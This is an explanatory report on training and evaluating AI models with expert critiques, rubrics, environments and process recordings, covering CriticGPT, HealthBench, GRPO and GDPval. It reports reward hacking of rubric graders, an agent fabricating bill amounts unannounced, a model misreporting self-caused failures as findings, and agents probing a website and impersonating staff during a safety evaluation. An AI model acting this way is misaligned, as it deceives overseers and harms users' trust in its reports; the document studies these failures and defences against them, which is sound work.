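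Experts can also steer an agent without retraining it. *Steering Agent Behavior via a Domain Expert-Driven Alignment-to-Optimization Bridge* (Pasfield, 2026), presented at the CAIS 2026 conference in May, demonstrated a system in which experts only have to label an agent's trajectories. Software uses the labels to calibrate a model that judges the agent, then rewrites the agent's instructions and reusable skills to improve its evaluations. An assistant that analyses baseball hitting improved by 15.7%, as measured by the calibrated judge. The figure does not show whether experts would agree that the assistant got better.

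### People and models as critics

Training on human judgments assumes that people can assess work more easily than they can produce it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) tested how far this holds for code and introduced a critic called CriticGPT. In OpenAI's earlier *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques.

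To train CriticGPT, OpenAI had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques mentioned it. OpenAI trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train CriticGPT.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% for ChatGPT's natural mistakes. But it reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did.

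These reviewers were typical of OpenAI's contractors, not the best available. McAleese and colleagues attributed the reviewers' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. The researchers thought some people could beat the models of the time. Models have improved greatly since, so an ordinary reviewer is now less likely to find what a leading model has missed in its own code.

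A critic doesn't need to be more capable than the author, however, if the critic knows something the author doesn't. Gemma 4 31B improved by 4 to 8 points from its own critiques when it had the reference information. Similarly, an accountant may reconcile accounts more slowly than a model but know how a particular firm treats attorneys' fees. Checking work can also take less effort than producing it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) found that OpenAI's later code reviewer caught a large share of known serious problems with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. With less computation, though, the reviewer's performance dropped faster on model-written code than on human-written code.

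Contractors who started from comments by the model CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than those who worked alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's own. According to OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a second trainer preferred the assisted critiques more than 60% of the time.

CriticGPT's help also seems to influence what contractors write. Assisted contractors reported more invented bugs and trivial complaints than unassisted ones, so they must have accepted some of CriticGPT's mistakes. They often kept or deleted its comments but less often added their own. If many experts start from the same model's list, their critiques could miss the same problems the model misses, and McAleese and colleagues warn that consistent new biases of this kind could make training worse.

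They also had CriticGPT look for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported one, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably uncovered real faults, but the difference overstates how much it helped reviewers find them, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged and the reviewers had just read an argument against each one.

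Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. Its successor can search the whole code base and run programs, and OpenAI deliberately let it miss some problems to avoid false alarms. Programmers change their code after 52.7% of its comments. For training, the company prefers a more sensitive critic, because false alarms do not waste a person's time. An expert who uses a model to help write training critiques falls between these two cases, because the aim is to find every fault but a person has to check each suggestion. OpenAI also calls over-reliance "a serious risk", because teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee. As a precaution, experts could write down the faults they see before reading the model's list, which would at least preserve a record of what they noticed on their own.

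## Rubrics and practice tasks written by experts

Experts can write a rubric for a task, which is a list of weighted criteria. A grader, usually a language model, can then use it to score thousands of attempts, more than experts could critique themselves. This lets developers apply reinforcement learning to work that has no answer a program can check.

### How an expert writes a rubric

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts write rubrics for the data company Surge AI. The expert writes a request and a reference answer, reads several model answers, and then explains in their own words what the user wants and why. Suppose a user fluently summarizes an economics article in Spanish and asks for help improving their Spanish. Criteria based only on the literal request would reward a list of beginners' vocabulary.

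Each criterion should cover the smallest requirement that is still meaningful on its own. For the law firm's reconciliation, one criterion could be that the answer moves $23,500 from an expense account to the recoverable costs. If the accountant split this into separate criteria for the amount and the two accounts, an answer that moved the money in the wrong direction could meet all three.

The expert then tests each criterion on the grader. They mark the reference answer by hand and check that the grader gives the same verdict, then edit the answer so that the verdict should change and check that it does. One criterion required a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the grader counted "his heart" as a violation, so its author defined alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonant sounds at the start of words. Experts also write the correct figure into a criterion so that the grader doesn't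 have to supply it. A second expert reviews the finished rubric.

Experts can also grade examples before anyone writes a rubric. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that researchers at the investment company Vanguard trained to rewrite questions so that a search system finds better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, such as whether the rewrite keeps the names and dates in the question. Before training, they compared the automated grader's scores with the experts' grades. The training questions were general search queries, though, so the experiment does not test financial expertise.

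### From verdicts to a score

The grader reads the request, the answer and the rubric, and decides which criteria the answer meets. A program then adds up the points. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers to health questions, includes criteria with negative points for things an answer should not do:

score = (points for criteria met − penalties triggered) / all positive points available

Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for finding the misplaced fees, 3 for citing the addendum and −4 for changing an entry that was already correct. An answer that finds the fees, leaves out the addendum and changes a correct entry scores (5 − 4) / (5 + 3) = 1/8, or 12.5%.

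*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives points for avoiding a mistake instead of subtracting points for making it. Under this formula, the same answer scores 5 out of 12, or 42%, and a blank page scores 4 out of 12 because it changes nothing. The choice of formula doesn't matter when training compares attempts at the same task, as described below, because both formulas put the attempts in the same order with the same relative gaps.

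The weights matter more, because points for correct details can offset a dangerous mistake. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic. Full correction would take 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours. An answer that recommended all 780 could still earn 5 points for using the right formula, 3 for using the patient's data and 2 for interpreting a test result, and lose only 1 for ignoring the risk of overcorrection. The positive criteria total 22 points, so HealthBench's formula would give this answer 9/22, or 41%, even though it recommends about five times the reference dose. A model wrote that rubric, but a physician's rubric would have the same problem if its weights were badly chosen.

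### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). The criteria come from 262 physicians in 60 countries, as *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports, and GPT-4.1 grades the responses.

OpenAI checked the grader against physicians on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. The physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on whether an answer met a criterion. Since 77% of the verdicts were "met", a grader that passed everything would often be right, so OpenAI used macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights "met" and "not met" equally. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a score of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for the physicians compared with one another and 0.698 for a different grader,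 Gemma 4 31B.

Both models therefore agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. That is a modest standard, since the physicians were split in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of a split, while real medical uncertainty had no effect. So some of the disagreement could disappear if the conversations contained more information.

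The check also covers only the 34 general criteria, not the thousands that physicians wrote for particular conversations. *MeditronFO* found that Gemma 4 31B graded more leniently than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria and more strictly on the general ones, so HealthBench scores from different graders are not comparable.

Later medical tests change the questions, the scoring or the language. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes two. HealthBench Professional has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries and adjusts scores for length. PhysicianBench gives an agent 100 tasks in a simulated patient-record system and grades 670 checkpoints. It uses programs to inspect the records, and rubrics to assess reasoning and documentation.

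*ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test, has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each and gives no credit to an answer that falls below a threshold of ten. An answer therefore can't earn points for just a few correct details, but a thorough answer can still earn them despite a fatal mistake. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) adapts HealthBench to Japan with clinicians' review. When two physicians graded the same 911 items from it, their agreement was an F1 of 0.756.

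### Training on rubric scores

Gunjal and colleagues, at Scale AI, used rubrics, previously a way to test models, to train them. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions. Models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, and GPT-4o mini graded the attempts. The best version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than the same model trained on a judge's ratings from 1 to 10 without a rubric. A model trained on science rubrics gained 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more reliable because GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench answers and may have rewarded habits that the model had learned from GPT-4o mini's grading mistakes during training.

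A smaller experiment compared physicians' rubrics with rubrics written by a model. It used 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
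| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Physicians' criteria and the best model-written criteria did about equally well. But the model needed a reference answer to write rubrics that good, much as the critics in CAFT needed reference information to write useful critiques. Experts can apparently contribute their knowledge to a rubric by providing an answer as well as by writing the criteria.

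Weights and penalties added little in a related test. Training with a full model-written rubric gave a score of 37.2%, with or without the penalties, and leaving out the weights gave 38.8%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that models write poor penalties because writing a good one requires anticipating how an answer will go wrong.

Other evidence favours human rubrics more strongly. Mehta and colleagues cite RubricBench, a 2026 test in which judges were about 27 percentage points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with model-written ones. RubricBench measures judging, not the models that result from training, which may partly explain why its result is stronger.

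None of these comparisons includes a reward model trained on preference labels. In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) replaced that kind of reward model with a rubric-based grader, and the models they trained improved consistently. The grader compares two answers, writes criteria about their differences and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. It follows a general guideline that an expert first drafted. The researchers still used about 2,000 human preference labels to refine the guideline, by checking the grader's verdicts against them.

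The strongest training results with criteria written by people come from Surge AI, which sells such criteria. Mehta and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on about 900 writing, scheduling and planning tasks with 10 to 40 criteria each. On new tasks of the same kind, the share of criteria it met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, about the same as a model 60 times its size that had not had this training. It also improved on two outside tests, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge. MultiChallenge consists of long conversations, whereas the training tasks were single requests.

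These figures come from one training run, and the study did not train the same model on cheaper, model-written rubrics, so it shows that experts' rubrics work but not how much better they are. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models trained on 1,000 to 3,000 examples with model-written rubrics did better than earlier systems trained on 16,000 to 90,000 examples, although those systems also differed in other ways.

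### What an environment contains

A reconciliation takes many actions, so the model also needs an environment to work in. Barber and Denain define an environment as the actions a model can take and the files and software that determine their effects. A task adds a request and a grader to the environment.

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment that Surge AI built around customer support at a fictional seller of computer parts. The table compares it with an environment for the law firm's accounts.

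| Part | Law firm's reconciliation | Corecraft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting files | The firm's 90 files | More than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and warranty policies |
| Tools | Software such as a file browser and a spreadsheet program | 23 tools, for example to search orders or process a return |
| Request | Reconcile the ledger of client costs with the main accounts | Deal with a support case, such as deciding whether a customer is due a refund |
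| Grader | A model with the task's 24 criteria | A model with criteria written by experts |

An attempt at the accounting task would go like this:

1. A program makes a fresh copy of the files and software.
2. The model reads the request, opens files and edits the accounts. Its changes stay in the copy for the rest of the attempt.
3. The model submits its answer, and the grader checks it against the 24 criteria.
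4. The program discards the copy, and training compares the score with those of other attempts that began from the same files.

One copy of a spreadsheet program can support hundreds of tasks, according to Barber and Denain. Coding environments often contain just one task, because setting up another software project is cheap.

Corecraft also reproduces some awkward features of real office software. Its search tool returns at most ten results and gives no warning when there are more. When GPT-5.2 was asked for all of a product's November orders, it received ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list.

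Surge AI trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 Corecraft tasks. After training, the model met every criterion on 36.8% of 150 new tasks, up from 25.4%. Its success rate also rose on two benchmarks it had not trained on, from 68.7% to 76.1% on the retail part of τ²-Bench and from 18.8% to 25.6% on Toolathlon, a test of long tasks with many software tools.

Corecraft's grader scores the final response, so a model that processed the wrong refund but described the right one could still get full marks. PhysicianBench's programs inspect the records themselves and could catch that kind of mistake.

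### Learning from a group of attempts

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same task. The result is the attempt's advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes every token in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model tries the reconciliation 64 times and succeeds twice, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.174. Each success gets an advantage of about +5.6 and each failure about −0.18, so the two successes have a large effect. If half the attempts succeed, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all 64 fail, every score equals the mean, so the attempts provide no training signal.

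On hard tasks, a model often fails every attempt. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt will fail all 64 attempts 27% of the time. With 16 attempts, the number Surge AI used for Corecraft, it will fail them all 72% of the time.

Rubrics help because they give partial credit. If four attempts meet 11, 11, 12 and 14 of the 24 criteria, their advantages are about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and +1.6, although none passes. Bansal and colleagues found that pass-or-fail scores differed between attempts in only 6.5% of groups. Scores that combined the experts' rubric with automatic measures of the search results differed in 44%, and the trained model found up to 6% more of the right documents in its top three results.

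Partial credit can also reinforce errors. If no attempt finds the $23,500, the one that meets 14 criteria still gets a positive advantage, and training makes everything in it more likely, including its conclusion that nothing needs correcting.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If 15 of 16 attempts have the same score and the other meets one more criterion, that attempt gets +3.9, however few points the criterion is worth. A grader's mistake on one criterion could therefore have as much effect as the only correct solution in a group.

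### What makes a task worth training on

Several of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to pass a task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. They also wanted a range of difficulty. One suggested including tasks that the model solves 0%, 5% and 30% of the time, because the hardest can become learnable as the model improves. A developer might drop a task when the model passes it about 70% of the time.

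A task that no model solves may be hard, or it may be impossible because a file is missing or the answer key is wrong. One founder tests for this with a blind solve, in which a second expert does the task without seeing the solution. If an accountant who has only the 90 files and the request also arrives at $23,500, the files must contain enough evidence. A blind solve can also show when two competent people would give different answers, one of which a rubric with a single required figure would mark as an error.

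Replicas of commercial software can be another weak point. One researcher complained that people have AI write copies of websites, and that the copies are so buggy that many environments are useless. A model that trains on a faulty spreadsheet program may learn to work around faults that the real program doesn't have. More accurate copies cost considerably more.

The interviewees thought task writers need knowledge of the field, skill in instructing models and a sense of how customers use the software more than they need machine learning expertise. These are the opinions of people in the industry, some of whom sell environments, and the interviews do not measure how much each kind of flaw harms training.

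### How models exploit rubrics and graders

The same interviewees most often named resistance to reward hacking as the quality that makes a task good. In coding tasks, for example, a model may look up a published solution or find the fix in a later version of the code that the task's builder forgot to remove. One founder said that closing such loopholes takes many rounds of checking.

When the grader is a language model, an answer can also earn points by appearing to meet a criterion. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, researchers at Meta found in 2025 that models were adding long, favourable evaluations of their own work to fool a rubric grader. Meta added criteria against such tricks and trained a model specifically to grade. Mehta and colleagues report that the trained grader agreed with people at an F1 of 0.728, compared with 0.515 for an ordinary model.

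Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI measured how the problem grows during training. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models checked the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met, and the researchers counted those that all three rejected. The shares below weight each criterion by its points.

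| Grader used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. The accounting examples here are invented:

- In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. It might identify the $23,500 but not move it.
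- In 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer had not stated. It might assume that the model had read the addendum.
- In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but not specific enough. It might advise the firm to review its attorneys' fees.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, reports the same pattern with a newer 8-billion-parameter model. On HealthBench's hardest questions, a stronger judge's score for the model's answers peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then fell, while the training grader's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

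Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that the model can't rely on the same easy points. They score all attempts at a task on the same reduced list, which keeps the scores comparable. Over the last 200 steps, with half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average score rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

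Those averages are still below the peaks that ordinary training reached much earlier, so stopping it then would have worked better. But developers can't tell from the training grader's score when to stop, and the stronger judge costs at least 20 times as much to run, so they can afford to use it only occasionally. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how much less likely it would be to write them without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked.

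Other researchers work on the rubrics or on detecting reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *ExecRubrics* (2026) makes criteria executable, with access to tools, because people and models can interpret a vague written criterion differently. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a grader known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them and to test ways of detecting the exploitation.

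### What a rubric leaves out

A more accurate grader can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to compare a model's answers from before and after medical training that used GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

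One likely reason is that it is easier to list what an answer should include than everything it should avoid. In the rubrics Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. A model can therefore gain points by writing more. Models wrote those rubrics, but inclusion also accounts for 76% of the weight in physicians' criteria in HealthBench.

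A rubric covers only the problems its author anticipated, while an accountant reading a finished reconciliation can object to anything in it. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in medicine. They took answers from OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one error into each, and scored both versions with the original rubric. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed warnings and invented studies. Clinicians who reviewed a sample judged that about 80% of the errors could change a diagnosis or treatment.

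The most common result was no change in score. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher only 60% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per case instead of 11, was barely better than guessing. In one example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored almost the same as the safe one.

Rubrics were best at catching an error when a criterion named the fact that the error changed. They often caught wrong treatments and failures to recognize an emergency, which physicians expect and write criteria for. They were much worse at catching wrong doses and numerical thresholds, although the reviewing clinicians agreed that these errors were serious. An answer may mention a dozen numbers, and few rubric writers would write a criterion for each. In the law firm's accounts, the criterion for $23,500 would catch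 an error in that figure, but not an unrelated invoice that the model had moved to the wrong account.

General criteria such as "the answer is medically accurate" cover more cases, but the grader then has to rely on its own knowledge. Farrow and colleagues also tried adding a criterion for each of their 13 types of error. With these criteria, the grader caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors, but it also flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training data ended.

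Finally, for answers whose original and altered versions had received the same rubric score, they had a model search for evidence on each claim. The model caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody had checked which of those flags were right, so a clinician would still need to review them.

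## What expert data measures and how failure is counted

Rubrics score a finished answer. Expert data can also show whether a model works the way an expert does and whether it reaches the same verdicts. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Deliverable, procedure and judgment

Someone grades the model's deliverable to measure its quality. Researchers compare the model's trajectory with an expert's process trace to measure how closely the model's procedure resembles the expert's. They measure agreement with an expert's judgment by giving the model and the expert the same cases and counting the matching verdicts, as Bridgewater did with its investors' labels.

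The table shows three invented attempts at the law firm's reconciliation.

| What the model does | Deliverable | Procedure | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a script that checks every invoice against the addendum, then moves the $23,500 | Pass | Fail: the accountant reads the invoices one by one | Pass |
| Opens the same files as the accountant in the same order, but moves $25,300 | Fail | Pass | Pass: it agrees that the fees are in the wrong account |
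| Moves the $23,500 in the same way as the accountant, but decides that the partners needn't hear about the error | Pass, if the rubric covers only the accounts | Pass | Fail: the accountant would report it |

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, includes a case much like the one in the last row. A client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly concluded that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't warn her, as a good adviser would have, that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale is delayed.

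A client mostly cares about the deliverable, while a colleague who has to check the work or take over halfway through cares more about the procedure. Judgment matters most when the model will grade other work.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of deliverables across a wide range of office jobs. The OpenAI researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance, frequency and relevance, involved working on a computer. GPT-4o classified the tasks, which came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. This process produced a list of 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

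The experts who wrote the tasks had an average of 14 years' experience and a minimum of four. OpenAI screened applicants with an interview, a background check and a quiz, and accepted fewer than 10% of them. Each expert turned a piece of real work into a request, usually with files attached, and supplied the deliverable. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which went through an average of five human reviews each. The published scores cover a public subset of 220 tasks, five for each occupation. A task in this subset takes an expert nearly seven hours on average.

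Other experts from the same occupation then compared a model's deliverable with the professional's, without knowing which was which. A comparison took more than an hour. Each model produced three deliverables per task and three people graded each one, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because the models' deliverables had recognizable traits. For example, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

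Graders rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as the professional's or better in 47.6% of comparisons, the best result. GPT-5 won outright in 39.0% of comparisons and the older GPT-4o in 12.5%. These scores are from 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced all of those tested. WorkFactory's more recent GDPval ratings don't update these scores, because the ratings are not win rates against professionals.

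GDPval's headline score therefore comes from experts' preference labels, so a winning deliverable can still contain a mistake that the other one shares. Agreement between two graders of the same deliverable was 71%, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Two graders picking winners at random would score 50%. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with people 66% of the time. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it runs on GPT-5 and models tend to favour their own output.

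The comparisons also mix correctness with presentation. GPT-5 was among the most accurate models but lost mainly because of formatting, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Instructions to convert its files to images and inspect them removed the squares and raised its win rate by about 5 points. Most of those instructions concerned layout and files, so little of the gain can reflect better professional knowledge. The researchers could separate these causes only because graders had to justify their choices in writing.

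The requests are also unusually complete. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse. The test excludes work that depends on conversation, proprietary software or extensive unwritten knowledge, so it measures how well a model carries out a clear brief.

### How agents and people do the same work

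Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied how work was done, as well as its results, in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*. For each of 16 tasks, such as analysing stock data or designing a logo, they hired three freelancers with relevant experience and recorded their screens and inputs. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

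The recordings were hard to compare directly because people averaged 981 actions per task and agents 34. A program therefore cut each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A model merged the pieces into steps, described each step's goal, and then matched the steps between pairs of recordings. The researchers corrected the matches by hand.

At this level, people and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, almost always in the same order. People who worked without AI were about as similar to one another, with an alignment of 84.0%. People and agents differed much more in their finer steps. Agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while people mostly used ordinary applications. Agents matched 34.9% of the finer steps of people who also wrote programs, but only 7.1% of those of people who used other tools.

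Although the agents followed the same outline as people, their success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower. In one task, an agent couldn't read the amounts on images of bills, so it invented plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it. Another agent had trouble reading company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for others. Wang and colleagues suggest that training may encourage such fabrication when it rewards a model merely for producing an output, but they did not test this.

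An agent given the steps a person had followed went through the bills one at a time and filled in the spreadsheet correctly. The same kind of help made no difference on a task where the agent already knew the steps but couldn't navigate to the files. These are single examples, but they suggest that recordings of procedure help most when a model is using the wrong procedure.

In October 2026, Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with a finer measure in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*. They reused 30 of the everyday Windows tasks from the earlier recordings of sighted and blind people, and labelled each action at several levels, including input action (a click), method ("edit") and goal (finishing a particular document). The scores below, out of 100, measure how similar the recurring patterns of labels are.

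| Level | Between sighted people | Between an agent and sighted people |
|---|---|---|
| Input actions | 86.2 | 42.8 |
| Methods | 76.8 | 73.5 |
| Goals | 76.8 | 77.5 |

The agent's methods were almost as similar to people's as people's were to one another, but its clicks and key presses were very different. Most of what agents left out was peripheral to the task, such as correcting a mistake, looking for help or closing spare windows. The agent pursued 45 distinct goals and the sighted group pursued 86, but that is a poor comparison because eight people did every task and the agent did each one only once.

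Claude Sonnet 5 assigned most of the labels and agreed with human annotators on methods 79.5% of the time, so small differences in similarity mean little. People also vary, even when they use the same method. Three screen-reader users took 42, 70 and 100 actions to convert a file, and the fastest just knew the right shortcut. A test of similarity to "the expert's procedure" therefore depends heavily on which expert it uses.

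### What counts as failure

Tests of professional work use at least six definitions of failure, and an attempt at the reconciliation could fail under any of them.

| Definition | Who or what decides | How the reconciliation could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final state | A program that inspects the files | The $23,500 is still in the expense account |
| Missed criterion | A grader with a rubric | The answer moves the money but omits another required point |
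| Loss to a person's work | An expert who compares two deliverables | The figures are right, but the accountant's version is clearer |
| Wrong step | A person or model that reads the trajectory | The model decides that nothing needs correcting, then later finds the error |
| Harmful act | A person or program that reviews the actions | The model sends clients' invoices to an outside website to read them |
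| Work a client would refuse | An evaluator who takes the client's position | The figures are right, but the file won't open |

OSWorld checks the final state. Mercor's APEX-Agents, built from the work of investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, counts a run as a success only if it meets every criterion. ProcessBench looks for the first wrong step. Step-level results need particular care because the share of fully correct steps, such as the 57.6% in CUA-Suite's test, is not the share of tasks that a model would finish.

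GPT-5's failure rate on GDPval depends heavily on what counts as failure. GPT-5 beat the professional's work outright in 39% of comparisons, so the rate is 61% if anything short of a win counts. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to rate the severity of GPT-5's losses. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in another 23% the expert thought the model's work was better. In the rest, the experts found the work usable but weaker than the professional's. If only unusable work counts as failure, the rate falls to at most 18%. If only catastrophic work counts, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud, it is under 2%.

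An agent can act harmfully while producing a good deliverable, and a grader that sees only the deliverable will miss it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists three events in October 2026 in which agents in another organization's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated its staff, though they did not reach any private data. A score for the agents' finished work would not have revealed the probing or impersonation.

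### Clients and employers as judges

The Remote Labor Index tests whether a paying client would accept an agent's work. Its tasks are freelance projects that a professional has already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the professional's. The "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the agent's deliverable is at least as good as the professional's.

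*AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reported that when the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%. Scale AI, which built the index with the center, analysed the rejected work and found that the quality was below what a client would accept in 45.6% of cases, and that the deliverable was incomplete or malformed in 35.7%, for example a truncated video or an empty folder. The center has since found that the newest models complete substantially more of the projects, so the 2.5% applies only to the agents of 2025.

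Claude Opus 4.1 had scored 47.6% on GDPval weeks earlier. Both tests give credit for matching a professional's work, so the scoring rule can't explain most of the gap. The tasks differ much more, since GDPval has clear briefs for mostly office documents, while many of the freelance projects call for video, sound or 3D models.

Epoch AI judged models by the standard it applies to its own employees. The test grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which one researcher tried to have agents do his work. In the larger version, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, data center research and experiment planning. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

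In October, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts every task as failed, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

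Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor in analysing a data center. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of capabilities.

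Epoch is a small research group and wrote and graded the tasks itself, so the results may not carry over to other employers. It also removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do, and now partly automates that work. Removing the task keeps the test difficult, but the score can't measure what share of Epoch's work AI could take over.

### One run or several

Agents' results vary from run to run, so a score also depends on how many runs count. Suppose a model tries the reconciliation ten times and succeeds three times. Its single-run success rate is 30%. Two other figures answer different questions: how often at least one of several runs succeeds, known as pass@k, and how often all of them do, known as pass^k. For n runs with c successes, the estimates are

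chance that at least one of k runs succeeds = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

chance that all k runs succeed = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

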